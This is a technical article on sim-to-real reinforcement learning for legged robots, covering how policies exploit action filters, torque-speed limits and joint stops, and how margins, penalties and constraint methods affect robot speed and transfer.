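Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used no low-pass filter on the torques and no learned motor model. Their policies still worked on the real robot on the first try, and it walked on grass, pebbles and slopes. They suggest this was because Solo12 is light and has fast motors, so the simulated and real robots differ less.

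This shows that a filter isn't always necessary, but the policies still trained with some smoothing. The reward penalised changes in the target angles and changes in those changes. The policy observed its last two actions, and training varied the PD gains and added sensor noise. The PD controller was also soft. With its stiffness gain of 3 newton-metres per radian, a sudden 0.3-radian jump in the target changes the torque by 0.9 newton-metres, compared with 12 at the gain of 40 used in earlier examples. Aractingi and colleagues did not test a policy trained without the smoothness penalties on hardware, so it is unclear which of these choices were necessary.

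### Can a policy undo the filter?

A policy can partly cancel a filter by exaggerating its commands. To move the smoothed target from y(old) to a desired value in one step, it only has to command

x = y(old) + (desired − y(old)) / α

With the α of 0.47 from the earlier example, a policy can make the smoothed target alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 radians by commanding +0.33 and −0.33. Exaggerating its commands in this way lets the policy keep the oscillation despite the filter. The policy needs to observe the filter's state for ordinary control, and it can use the same observation to set how much it exaggerates. Apparently no published study measures how often trained policies do this.

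Limiting the raw command before it enters the filter makes it harder for a policy to get around the smoothing by sending huge commands. In *From Knowing to Doing*, the network's output stays between −1 and 1, so with an α of 0.1 the smoothed action can move at most 0.2 per update. A clip placed after the filter, as in the modular robots, limits only how far the joint target can go. The policy can still send huge raw commands to move the target quickly within that range.

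A policy can't undo a hard rate cap, because a larger command still moves the target by at most Δ. It can't undo increment actions with a bounded u either. Both still let the policy shake the target slightly. A cap of 5 radians per second allows a 0.1-radian swing, which would change the torque by 4 newton-metres at a stiffness gain of 40, so a stiff controller needs a tighter cap.

Penalties can discourage a policy from exaggerating its commands. The Jueying researchers point out that a filter limits the frequency of commands but not their size, so a policy could still exploit large, slow motions. They therefore added a training loss on the distance between the policy's raw target angle and the joint's current angle. This loss is large for exaggerated commands, which are far from the current angle, but it also penalises any deliberate movement. The hopping robot's penalty is more selective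 because it applies only to the distance that remains after the joint has had a step to move. CAPS and similar methods penalise changes in the network's raw output, so they also discourage exaggeration if the engineer combines them with a filter.

An engineer can check whether the policy exaggerates its commands by recording them before and after the filter. A smooth output from an input that swings sharply back and forth suggests that the policy is compensating for the filter. The engineer can then keep the filter, replace the idealised motor with a more accurate model and measure the drop in return, which is the exploitation gap for the motor model.

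The recording will not reveal slow exploits. The robot in the earlier example, which gains energy by timing its landings, might hop only twice a second, and a 5 Hz filter passes 93% of that motion. The filter's delay is the same on every hop, so the policy can learn to send its commands 30 milliseconds earlier.

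## Should simulated joint, speed and torque limits sit below the hardware ratings?

Simulated limits should usually sit at or slightly below the robot's real limits, but one torque rating and one speed rating per joint do not describe those limits, because the torque a motor can deliver falls as the joint speeds up. A simulator that ignores this lets a policy rely on motions the robot cannot perform, and lowering both ratings by 10% hardly helps. Studies of a hopping robot and a sprinting quadruped found policies exploiting this error. The evidence for an extra margin below accurate limits is weaker, because studies of margins measure how often a robot exceeds a limit, not how much reward the policy earned from inaccurate physics.

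### Peak and continuous torque

Motors have two torque ratings. *Tutorial 3*, a guide to modelling robot motors, defines rated torque as the most a motor can deliver continuously without overheating, and peak torque as the most it can deliver briefly. A motor's windings heat up roughly with the square of the torque. A motor with a continuous rating of 10 newton-metres and a peak of 30 therefore heats nine times as fast at its peak, so it can spend only about a ninth of the time there, even if it rests the remainder of the time.

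Training episodes often last 10 or 20 seconds, which is usually too short for a motor to overheat. A policy limited only by peak torque can therefore learn to walk in a deep crouch that would overheat the real knees after a few minutes. Limiting it to continuous torque would prevent this, but would also rule out jumps that the robot can make. A better approach is to allow the peak while keeping the root-mean-square torque below the continuous rating. A knee that delivers 30 newton-metres for 10% of the time and 3 for the rest has a root-mean-square torque of 9.9, which is just acceptable if the continuous rating is 10. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid, penalises squared torque, which discourages heating in the same way.

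Even the peak torque rating takes some calculation. In its guide to simulated motors, NVIDIA multiplies the controller's maximum current by the motor's torque per ampere, the gear ratio and the gear efficiency, then uses the result unless another limit is lower. With 20 amperes, 0.1 newton-metres per ampere, a gear ratio of 9 and an efficiency of 90%, the joint can deliver 16.2 newton-metres. Leaving out the gear losses would raise the simulated limit to 18 newton-metres.

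### Full torque at full speed

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current, until at the no-load speed it can produce no torque at all. Newton limits the torque in the direction of motion to

maximum torque = min(S × (1 − speed / no-load speed), C)

where S is the torque the supply voltage could produce at standstill and C is the cap set by the current limit. Suppose S is 60 newton-metres, C is 30 and the no-load speed is 20 radians per second. Many simulators instead use a box limit, which allows full torque at any speed up to the maximum:

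| Joint speed (rad/s) | Real motor (N·m) | Box limit (N·m) | Box limit, both ratings cut by 10% (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| 18 | 6 | 30 | 27 |

The real motor delivers at most 300 watts, at 10 radians per second, but the box formed by the separate torque and speed limits allows almost 600. With the 10% margin, the simulated joint still has 4.5 times the real torque at 18 radians per second, and at low speed it has less torque than the real joint.

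In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what policies do with the extra torque by training a 12-kilogram one-legged robot to do a front flip. A policy trained with box limits completed the flip in its own simulation, but under realistic torque limits it pushed off too weakly and landed before it had finished rotating. A policy trained with the realistic limits completed the flip in simulation and on the physical robot.

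This is close to the two-policy test for an exploitation gap, and the second policy's success shows that the task is possible. Kang and colleagues published the motion but not the returns, so the gap can't be quantified, and they did not run the first policy on the robot. The result is still direct evidence of exploitation, because the first policy's flip worked only with torque that the motor cannot produce.

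*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on BlackPanther2, a 36.5-kilogram quadruped. The team trained policies in Isaac Gym under different motor limits, then tested them in MuJoCo under realistic constraints. The policy trained with a box limit reached 11.0 metres per second, compared with 11.7 for a simple sloping limit and 12.4 for the most detailed and most restrictive limit. The box-trained policy also pitched and rolled more. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting torque that was unavailable in the test. They give only one figure per method, so chance may account for some of the difference, and they don't report returns from the training simulations.

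Tao and colleagues build a margin into their limit by assuming that the motor can use only 95% of the available voltage. For the example motor, this lowers the torque at 15 radians per second by 20%, from 15 to 12 newton-metres, but leaves the torque at low speed unchanged. The margin therefore acts mainly at high speed, where a policy gains most from an optimistic motor model. Tao and colleagues did not test other margins.

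*Booster Lab* keeps the rectangular limit but shrinks it to fit inside the measured torque-speed curve. It sets the maximum torque and speed at the curve's knee point, where torque starts to fall. The Booster T1's knee joints are limited to 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians per second. For the example motor, the limits would be 30 newton-metres and 10 radians per second. This prevents the policy from using torque the motor can't produce, but it also rules out speeds above 10 radians per second that the real joint can reach under lighter loads.

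A robot can exceed its total power limit even when every joint stays within its own limits. *ZEST* (2026), a study of athletic robot motions, reports that the quadruped Spot adds up the power its motors would need and cuts their torques when the total is too high. Twelve of the example motors could each stay within their limits and together need 3.6 kilowatts, more than a battery might supply. The researchers added this power limit to the simulator before training Spot to do continuous backflips. Fixed joint limits can also be too strict. For the Atlas humanoid's ankles, where the available torque depends on the pose, the researchers found that fixed limits substantially underestimated what the joints could deliver.

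### Clipping in the motor model

The simplest way to impose a torque limit is to clip torques to that limit before the simulator applies them. The policy then can't exceed the limit, however much reward it would gain by doing so. *OmniXtreme* (2026), a study of fast humanoid motions, clips torque to a limit that falls as joint speed rises.

The policy can still exploit torque clipping. With a stiffness gain of 40 newton-metres per radian and a limit of 15 newton-metres, a target 0.375 radians away produces full torque, so more distant targets add no torque. If the policy sets a target 1 radian away, the PD controller in effect acts as a switch, applying a constant 15 newton-metres, and the damping term has no effect until the torque computed before clipping drops below 15.

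A policy may learn to command more torque than the simulator allows, which is harmless if the real motor saturates at the same torque. But if the engineer chose 15 as a pessimistic limit for a motor that can deliver 18, the robot can push up to 20% harder than it did in training. The engineer should therefore program the lower limit into the robot's controller as well.

According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_base_cfg*, the physics engine actively brakes a joint that exceeds its speed limit. A real motor may have no such brake, so a policy could learn to let a leg swing into the limit, for example just before a landing, and rely on the engine to slow it down. According to the same source, a very tight speed limit can also stop the solver from converging. A limit lowered to prevent exploitation could therefore introduce numerical errors that a policy could exploit.

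*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can limit torque and joint range directly, but not the force between foot and ground. That force follows from the motion, so the policy has to learn to keep it low.

### A soft range inside the joint stops

Robot joints have mechanical end stops, which simulators usually treat as unbreakable supports that use no motor torque. A policy can therefore straighten a knee against its stop and stand on the locked leg, or swing a limb into the stop instead of braking it. This is not always exploitation, because real stops can carry some load, but they also wear, flex and break. A simulated joint can also move past its stop. In *Simulation disrespecting joint limits*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that moving one joint pushed another beyond its limit.

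To keep a policy off a joint's stops, engineers define a soft range inside the true one and penalise the policy for leaving it. If a joint can turn from −1 to 1 radian, a range factor of 0.9 gives a soft range of −0.9 to 0.9, with a margin of 0.1 radians at each end. The software has to shrink the range around its middle. If it just multiplies both limits by 0.9, a joint that turns from 0 to 2 radians gets a soft range of 0 to 1.8, with no margin at the lower stop.

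A margin of 0.1 radians between the soft limit and the hard stop protects against leaning on the stop but not against fast impacts. At 10 radians per second, the joint crosses this margin in 10 milliseconds, but a policy that acts 50 times a second chooses a new action only every 20 milliseconds. Stopping within the margin would also require a deceleration of 500 radians per second squared, which takes 25 newton-metres of torque for a limb with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m². The policy therefore has to start slowing the joint before it reaches the soft limit.

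A penalty also permits violations that earn more reward than it subtracts. Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever a knee of their simulated hopper was at its limit and added 1 for each metre per second of forward speed. A hopper that gained more than half a metre per second by hitting its stop would still earn more reward overall.

### Margins in released code

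Published margins vary more than the common figure of 0.9 suggests:

| Software or study | Limit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab, default | Joint range | 1.0 |
| LeggedGym-Ex, default | Joint range, speed and torque | 1.0 |
| ADVRHumanoids, example | Joint range | 0.9 |
| *Push the Limit*, humanoid sprinting | Joint speed and torque | 0.9 |
| *Push the Limit*, hip pitch | Torque | 0.8 |
| Tao and colleagues | Motor voltage | 0.95 |

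The two defaults provide no margin. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_cfg* explains that the range factor doesn't affect the simulation, only rewards or episode endings that an engineer has set up to use it. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, which documents an extension of the legged_gym training code, describes its factors as thresholds for penalties. ADVRHumanoids uses 0.9 as an example in the documentation for its robot control software.

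The strength of the penalty matters as much as the threshold. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trained a full-size humanoid to sprint, gives its speed-limit penalty a weight of 5 and its torque penalties a weight of 0.01. If the torque penalty counts newton-metres above the threshold, exceeding it by 10 reduces the reward by only 0.1, while matching the commanded velocity adds up to 5. A small gain in speed would outweigh that penalty, so the 0.8 margin at the hip may do little to limit torque in practice.

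Some released limits are too loose to restrain a policy. NVIDIA's *Tutorial 13* lists limits of 300 newton-metres and 100 radians per second for most leg joints of the Unitree H1 humanoid. Together, these would allow 30 kilowatts per joint. The speed limit may not apply, because the tutorial uses Isaac Lab's implicit motor model, which ignores that setting according to comments in the code. An engineer should check the torques and speeds a policy actually reaches, not just the configuration file.

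Yu and colleagues varied the torque limit of the Unitree A1 quadruped between 15 and 25 newton-metres during training, well below the 33 that Chen and colleagues allowed on the same robot. They also stopped rewarding speed above 2.5 metres per second, to keep the policy from exploiting unrealistic movements to run faster. They tested only in simulation and did not isolate the effect of either choice.

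### Taking away future reward

Instead of charging a fixed price, an engineer can end the episode when the robot exceeds a limit, so that it earns nothing more. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, use a graded version. At each step the algorithm calculates

δ = p × min(violation / worst recent violation, 1)

and takes the largest δ over all the limits. It then multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can still learn how to recover. The hyperparameter p sets how severe the worst violation is.

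With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, the future reward adds up to about 100 steps' worth. A δ of 0.05 removes about 5 of those steps, or a tenth of a second of reward at 50 actions per second, and a δ of 0.25 removes half a second. A policy can therefore still learn to break a limit if a brief violation gains more reward than it loses. The same violation loses more reward as the policy improves, because the formula scales each violation relative to the worst recent one. At a p of 0.25, exceeding a torque limit by 0.5 newton-metres gives a δ of 0.06 when the worst recent excess is 2 newton-metres, but 0.25 once the worst is also 0.5.

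The method assumes that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, the policy could gain by violating a limit to avoid future penalties. *IndustReal*'s overlap weighting has the same problem.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested a torque limit on the Solo-12 quadruped, whose motors should not exceed 3 newton-metres. In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded that torque in at least one joint 0.5% of the time. On the physical robot, crossing stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, the average was also 0.5%. The policy therefore still rarely exceeded the limit after transfer, even on terrain that requires more effort. The study did not measure exploitation, but because the simulator did not have to clip the torque at 3 newton-metres, training would have done little to make the policy depend on clipping.

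### A constraint in the learning algorithm

Constrained learning algorithms treat the limit as a separate requirement. Many of them maximise reward while keeping the expected total of violations under a budget:

average of (c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …) ≤ ε

Here cₜ is the violation at step t, γ is the discount factor and ε is the budget. The policy can concentrate its violations where they increase reward most. If the budget allows violations 1% of the time, a 10-second episode can contain 0.1 seconds of torque the real robot cannot produce, which is enough for one take-off.

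A budget makes sense for heat, which builds up over time, but less so for limits that cause immediate failure when exceeded. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), exceeding the current limit shuts the robot down and landing too fast can break it, so the researchers end the episode when either happens. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for simulated human walking, treating excessive ground force as a sign of a deteriorating gait rather than as use of a budget.

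Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method, CaT, with N-P3O, their own reproduction of a constrained algorithm. N-P3O exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time and scored 593 points, while CaT scored 683. A better-tuned reproduction might have done better.

Another option is to build the limit into the policy's output so that the policy cannot exceed it. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) does this to limit how far each joint can move in one control step. Earlier methods often applied one spherical limit to all the joints together, which wastes most of the range when the joints' limits differ greatly. If one joint can move ten times as far per step as another, the largest circle that fits within both limits covers only 8% of the allowed combinations. The new method scales each joint separately. On MuJoCo benchmarks,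 it had no violations and matched the return of an unconstrained policy. The paper also applies it to simulated H1 and G1 humanoids, using the official joint specifications. The method only prevents commands from crossing the limit, so a policy can still operate right at the boundary, as it can with clipping.

### How far below the limit to start

The soft limits that Panchal and colleagues used on the Unitree G1 work like CaT with a margin added. To test the margin, they kept the limits fixed in simulation and changed where the penalty starts:

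| Penalty starts at | Arm acceleration over its limit | Leg acceleration over its limit | Error in walking speed | Return for following the commanded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the limit | 0.16% of steps | 0.19% | 0.30 m/s | 37.2 |
| 70% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.30 m/s | 35.0 |
| 50% | 3.50% | 1.13% | 0.40 m/s | 27.5 |

Moving the start from 90% to 70% reduced violations by little more than the variation between runs. Moving it to 50% made training collapse, and the robot then broke its limits far more often. Under the formula, when an arm joint is at 75% of its limit, the chance of losing all future reward at each step is zero with the 90% setting, 15% with the 70% setting and 38% with the 50% setting. The 50% setting penalizes ordinary movements so heavily that the policy learns little about which ones are better, which helps to explain the collapse.

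Panchal and colleagues recorded how an ordinary walking policy moved and based these limits on its normal range, not on motor ratings. They chose the 70% setting for the robot. With that setting, the robot finished every run unaided while carrying a 1.2-kilogram load in one hand, whereas the baseline needed an operator to step in. This is a good transfer result, but it doesn't compare different margins.

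In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a simulated space robot's limits were set below those of the hardware. Over 1,000 trials, the policy exceeded its joint torque limit in 0.02% of control steps. With this margin, a small excess over the training limit can still be within the hardware limit. The training method also greatly affects how often a policy exceeds its limits. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the policy exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time with soft constraints and 13.92% without them. The researchers caution that these figures measure how often the robot exceeded the limit, not by how much. An engineer also needs to know the largest excess, because the margin has to cover it.

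A margin also makes sense when training and use load the joints differently. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a legged robot to turn itself in mid-flight by swinging its legs. Legs in the air meet almost no resistance and can swing extremely fast, so the researchers set the no-load speed for this task below the manufacturer's value.

### Damage that a motor limit does not prevent

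Kang and colleagues' hopper also showed that a robot can break while its motors stay within their limits. The landing from its second flip fractured a gear in the ankle because the ground pushed back through the leg with more force than the gear could take. Limiting motor torque does not limit that force.

They therefore added a limit on the load that contacts put on each joint. The simulator calculates this load from the contact impulses and averages it over each control step. A penalty grows as the load nears the limit. Because an impact is so brief that the penalty alone might not prevent it, a severe overload also has a 50% chance of ending the episode. The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest. The estimated peak load on the gear was about 17 newton-metres instead of 21, and the robot completed eight flips without breaking.

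Comparing two trials with eight on one robot can't give a failure rate, but the lower peak load supports the explanation. The result concerns wear and transfer. The hard landing was physically possible, so the first policy did not exploit unrealistic motion, but it did benefit from a simulated gear that could not break.

### Tightening limits during training

Strict limits can stop a policy from learning at all. Chane-Sane and colleagues used more than 60 limits, and when any violation ended all future reward, their policies earned no reward. If an untrained robot broke each of 60 of these limits independently on 5% of steps, it would complete only 4.6% of steps without a violation, so it would almost never experience the reward that a good sequence of actions would earn.

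They solved this by raising p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most limits, including torque and joint speed. Only collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces had a p of 1 from the start. The bicycle researchers went further by starting with only the joint position limits and tightening the others over later rounds of training, so the robot could learn the basic flip first.

Gradually tightening the limits may speed up learning more than it changes the result. When the walking study tested its method, *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, on one simulated human body, removing the gradual increase mainly affected early training, and later behaviour was similar. However, that test rewarded only walking speed, and a flip that the robot has to discover may depend more on loose early limits.

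Loose limits early in training, like coarse timesteps, also give a policy time to learn an exploit. Enforcing the motor's true torque curve throughout training and loosening only the margins below it is safer. The policy can then explore the robot's full capabilities without practising motions the hardware can't perform.

### Staying where the simulator is accurate

A speed limit far below the hardware's rating can also help because simulators are often more accurate for slow motion. In *Tactile Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Real-to-Sim Image Translation*, Church, Hadsell and colleagues (2021) trained a UR5 robot arm with a touch sensor to follow edges and surfaces, roll balls and push objects. For most experiments they capped its speed at 10 millimetres and 5 degrees per second and sent 10 commands per second, so each command could move the sensor by at most a millimetre. When they sent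 the same predefined and random commands to the simulated and real arms, they noticed no significant difference in the sensor's position and orientation.

At that speed, the arm's inertia and motor limits hardly matter, so a policy has little to gain from errors in how either is simulated. But the comparison measures physical accuracy, and the researchers did not repeat it at higher speeds, so it doesn't show how low the cap had to be.

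The cap also didn't remove other errors. When the arm followed the edge of a square, its average error was 1.47 millimetres on the real robot and 0.63 in simulation. Church and colleagues link the difference to an oscillation that was already present in simulation and grew on the real arm because of longer delays. They suspect that the oscillation came from clipping the policy's actions to a fixed range, which made the extreme values more common. That would mean the policy commanded its maximum speed more often.

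A fifth task, balancing an object on the sensor's tip, worked in simulation but was never run on the robot, because training had succeeded only with settings beyond the UR5's capabilities. Moving the arm more slowly was not an option, because the object would fall. For tasks like this, the engineer needs simulated limits that match the real arm, and may find that the arm cannot do the task.

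## Do conservative settings make robots slow or timid?

Pessimistic settings can make a robot slower or more timid than it needs to be, while accuracy settings usually don't. A pessimistic setting can take away the force or speed that a fast motion needs. It can also make the motion look more dangerous than it is, or penalize clumsy early attempts so heavily that the policy learns to avoid the motion. Engineers trained some of the fastest robots of 2026 with torque penalties and randomized physics, so these effects are not inevitable.

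### A fifth less force, a third less height

Suppose a robot of mass m crouches, then pushes off with a constant leg force F while its body rises by a distance d. Gravity cancels mg of that force, so by take-off the legs have given the body an energy of (F − mg)·d. The body keeps rising until all of that energy has turned into height:

mgh = (F − mg)·d, so h = (F/mg − 1)·d

If the robot pushes off with a force of 2.5 times its body weight over 20 centimetres, it jumps 30 centimetres. If the engineer cuts the force by 20%, to twice body weight, the robot jumps only 20 centimetres, a third less. The force needed to support the robot's weight stays the same, so the whole cut reduces the force left to accelerate it upward. Halving the original force would reduce the jump to 5 centimetres.

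Some skills become impossible. The 20% cut shortens the time in the air from 0.49 to 0.40 seconds, which is too short for a flip that takes 0.45 seconds. The cut also limits running, because the upward force from the ground, averaged over a stride, has to equal the robot's weight. A robot that can push with 2.5 times its weight therefore needs to touch the ground at least 40% of the time, and one that can push with only twice its weight needs at least 50%.

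This holds only if the real legs can push with a force of 2.5 times body weight. If they can manage only twice body weight, the real robot won't gain the extra 10 centimetres.

### When fast motion looks dangerous

A conservative setting can also leave the robot able to run but make running score lower on average than walking. Say a gallop earns 100 points if the robot stays up and 20 if it falls, while a walk always earns 80. The gallop ends in a fall 5% of the time on the real floor, so it averages 96 points. If the engineer lowers the simulated friction until the gallop ends in a fall 30% of the time, its average drops to 76 and the robot learns to walk instead.

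Domain randomization can have the same effect, because some of the sampled floors are slippery and a policy that can't tell which floor it is on needs one gait that works on all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that such a policy may behave conservatively even when the robot's parameters are exactly as expected.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, measured this trade-off on Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. They varied ten quantities in training, including mass by 20% either way, inertia by 50%, floor friction from 0.5 to 1.25 and sensor delay up to 40 milliseconds. They tested trotting controllers in simulators that each differed from the default in one parameter. The returns of the randomized controllers varied less but were lower on average. Training with random pushes had a similar effect. When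 only the inertia changed, the controller trained without randomization reached a higher peak return but could lose much of that return when the inertia differed from its training value.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the controllers trained with randomization had learned to behave conservatively. That is probably right, but the return combined distance covered with a penalty on energy, so a lower return doesn't necessarily mean a slower robot. Randomization also makes learning harder, and every controller had the same limit of 7 million training steps, so some of the loss may come from unfinished training.

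Randomization helped on the physical robot. For each method, Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers, picked the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each three times. This is a demanding test because picking by simulated return favours controllers that exploit the simulator. The best method combined randomization with a small set of observations, and in all nine of its runs the robot trotted more than 3 metres without falling.

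More recent evidence on the width of randomization is mixed. Cha and colleagues compared three sets of randomization ranges for their humanoid TOCABI. The typical error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with the ranges they chose, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. They attribute the larger error with wider ranges to conservative behaviour, but narrower ranges increased the error more. The error doesn't show whether the robot walked too slowly or just unevenly.

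*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no speed gain from removing randomization. A policy trained and tested in simulation without randomization averaged 2.6 metres per second, slightly less than with it, and survived about as often. The comparison covered 4,000 simulated robots but only one random seed. On the real bicycle, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

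### Penalties that end the attempt

A policy may never find a motion that is possible and worth the risk, because its early attempts are bad. A robot learning to jump falls many times before it lands once. If the penalty for each fall is larger than the reward for a half-finished jump, standing still scores best for a long time.

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes timid behavior in a policy trained to make a Unitree G1 humanoid copy human athletes. When the policy had to imitate a jump, it often failed early in training and learned to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for landing badly. The penalty for ending an episode early had a weight of 200, while the eight rewards for matching the human motion had weights between 0.5 and 2.1.

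Early in training, an episode ended only when the robot strayed 1.5 metres from the reference motion, and this limit gradually tightened to 0.3 metres. Episodes also started at random points in the motion, so the policy could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

ASAP is better known for its criticism of randomization, which Gao and colleagues say can produce "overly conservative policies" and hold back agile skills. Their experiments don't test this directly. The main results compare four ways of handling the difference between simulators, but none of the four is clearly randomization alone, and all the starting policies were trained with basic randomization.

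The closest test involved fine-tuning policies with random noise added to their actions. Moderate noise reduced tracking error in a second simulator compared with no fine-tuning, but not as much as the paper's own method did. The test measured how accurately the policies moved after transfer between simulators, so it provides little evidence about timidity.

### Why accuracy settings are different

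Using a smaller timestep or more solver iterations doesn't weaken the motors, make the floor more slippery than the real one, or add a penalty for falling. If a robot slows down under these finer settings, most likely either its speed depended on a numerical error or the slower simulation left too little time for training. The engineer can check whether training time was the cause by training longer.

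More accurate physics can even make a robot faster. Tan and colleagues first trained a policy for the Minitaur robot with the Bullet engine's default motor model, and it learned only a slow walk. They suspect that the default model damped the joints too heavily. The real robot fell immediately when it ran this policy.

They then measured the robot's parts, replaced the motor model and added the delays measured on the hardware. After these changes, most training runs produced a gallop, at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. The new motor model did not produce more torque than the real motor, since it included the drop in torque at high speed and high current. These changes corrected the model, not the timestep or solver, but they show that an inaccurate simulator can make a policy timid.

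Randomization could not replace correcting the simulator. Controllers trained with random pushes in the uncorrected simulator scored well in simulation but poorly on the robot. Controllers trained with the same kind of pushes in the corrected simulator had similar returns in simulation and on the robot.

### Searching only where the simulator is right

Some methods produce caution by design. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the transferability approach, which takes the simulator's limits into account when searching for a controller. The algorithm tries a few controllers on the physical robot and compares the results with the simulation. It uses these comparisons to learn to predict how well the simulation will match reality for controllers it has not yet tried on the robot. It then looks for controllers that score well in simulation and are also predicted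 to behave similarly in reality.

This approach guards directly against exploitation of the simulator and needs few hardware trials. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) lists 15 trials for a robot navigating mazes, about 10 for a walking quadruped and 25 for a six-legged robot with a damaged leg.

According to the same survey, which Mouret co-wrote, the main drawback is that the method finds only controllers that perform similarly in simulation and reality, and simulators tend to be accurate for static gaits but inaccurate for highly dynamic ones. Suppose a crawl reaches 0.2 metres per second in both, while a bound reaches 0.6 in simulation and 0.45 on the robot. The bound is more than twice as fast on the robot, but a strict match requirement rejects it because the simulator overestimated its speed.

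How timid the policy is depends on the simulator. Minitaur's real gallop was only 12% slower than its simulated one, so the gallop would have passed a moderately strict requirement. Penalizing a learned model's uncertainty can make a policy similarly cautious by keeping it close to the model's training data.

### Fast robots trained with conservative settings

*Push the Limit* is the clearest recent example that conservative settings need not make a robot slow. Its 1.8-metre humanoid ran 100 metres on a real track in about 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. The policy trained in Isaac Lab with a timestep of 5 milliseconds and a decimation of 4. Training randomized friction, mass and motor parameters, delayed the motors' response and penalised torque near the limit. The researchers did not train a version without these precautions, so the robot might have been even faster without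 them.

The reward and the network mattered more in the tests the researchers did run. Above about 4 metres per second, each footfall twists the torso quickly from side to side. Rewarding a steady turning rate therefore encourages the policy to slow down, which reduces the twisting. Rewarding the direction of travel instead restored fast turns. A simpler network that could not pick out patterns in the robot's recent motion levelled off near 6.0 metres per second in simulation, when the command was 6.5. Without these tests, an engineer might have blamed the torque penalty for the slow running.

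In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) entered a Unitree G1 in races of 100, 400 and 1,500 metres. Heat limited how far the robot could run. Before they dealt with the heating, the robot's built-in protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell. They trained their policies in Isaac Lab at 50 actions per second, penalised squared torque at the hip joint that ran hottest, and simulated the loss of motor torque as the motors warmed up.

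The tightest speed limit applied only on race day, not during training. The endurance policy learned to follow commanded speeds of up to 5.46 metres per second, and the sprint policy up to 6.20. On race day, a separate program capped the commanded speed at 4.0 for most of the longer races and 5.6 for the sprint, and lowered it further if the motor electronics got too hot. This is a sensible way to handle a limit that depends on the day, because if the cap turns out to be too strict, the engineer can raise it without training a new policy.

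These are results about transfer to hardware. Neither study measured an exploitation gap.

### Was the fast motion real?

Caution is good if the fast motion only worked in simulation. For example, Tao and colleagues' quadruped ran fastest under realistic constraints after training with the strictest motor limit.

Yu and colleagues found something similar when they changed the reward. They trained four simulated robots with randomized physics, then tested them in simulators with different physics engines, delays, motors or terrain, where a fast policy that falls over gets a lower return than a careful one. Quadrupling the reward for staying upright raised the return in these simulators for all four tasks, by between 16% and 85%.

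To find out whether a limit is too strict, an engineer can retrain with the limit relaxed and run both policies on the robot:

| The policy trained with the relaxed limit is | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Faster in simulation and on the robot | The strict limit was holding the robot back |
| Faster in simulation, but slower or less stable on the robot | The extra speed relied on wrong physics, or the gait is brittle |
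| No faster in either | The reward, the network or the training is setting the pace |

Suppose the strict policy runs at 2.0 metres per second both in simulation and on the robot, while the relaxed one runs at 3.0 in simulation and 2.6 on the robot. The strict limit was slowing the robot by 0.6 metres per second, and the other 0.4 of the apparent gain wasn't real. If the relaxed policy had reached only 1.8 on the robot, the strict limit would have been worth keeping. Either way, the relaxed policy should run under more accurate simulator settings before it runs on the robot, since finding a large exploitation gap there may prevent a broken leg.

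If the limit turns out to be too strict, the engineer can find out why by putting the fast policy back under the strict settings and continuing to train it. If the policy can no longer run, the limit has removed force or speed that running needs. If it can run at first but training gradually turns the run back into a walk, running scores worse under the strict physics or penalties. If it keeps running and scores higher than the original strict policy, that original policy had never discovered how to run.

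### Changing the limits during training

If a policy never discovers a motion, it needs easier conditions at the start of training. ASAP provides them with its shrinking tolerance. *HuMBLE* (2026), which teaches robots to move in the style of recorded humans, provides them with easier terrain. Its teacher policy, which later trains the final one, starts on flat ground and moves to rough terrain only after the midpoint of its training, so that it can learn the style before it has to cope with uneven footing.

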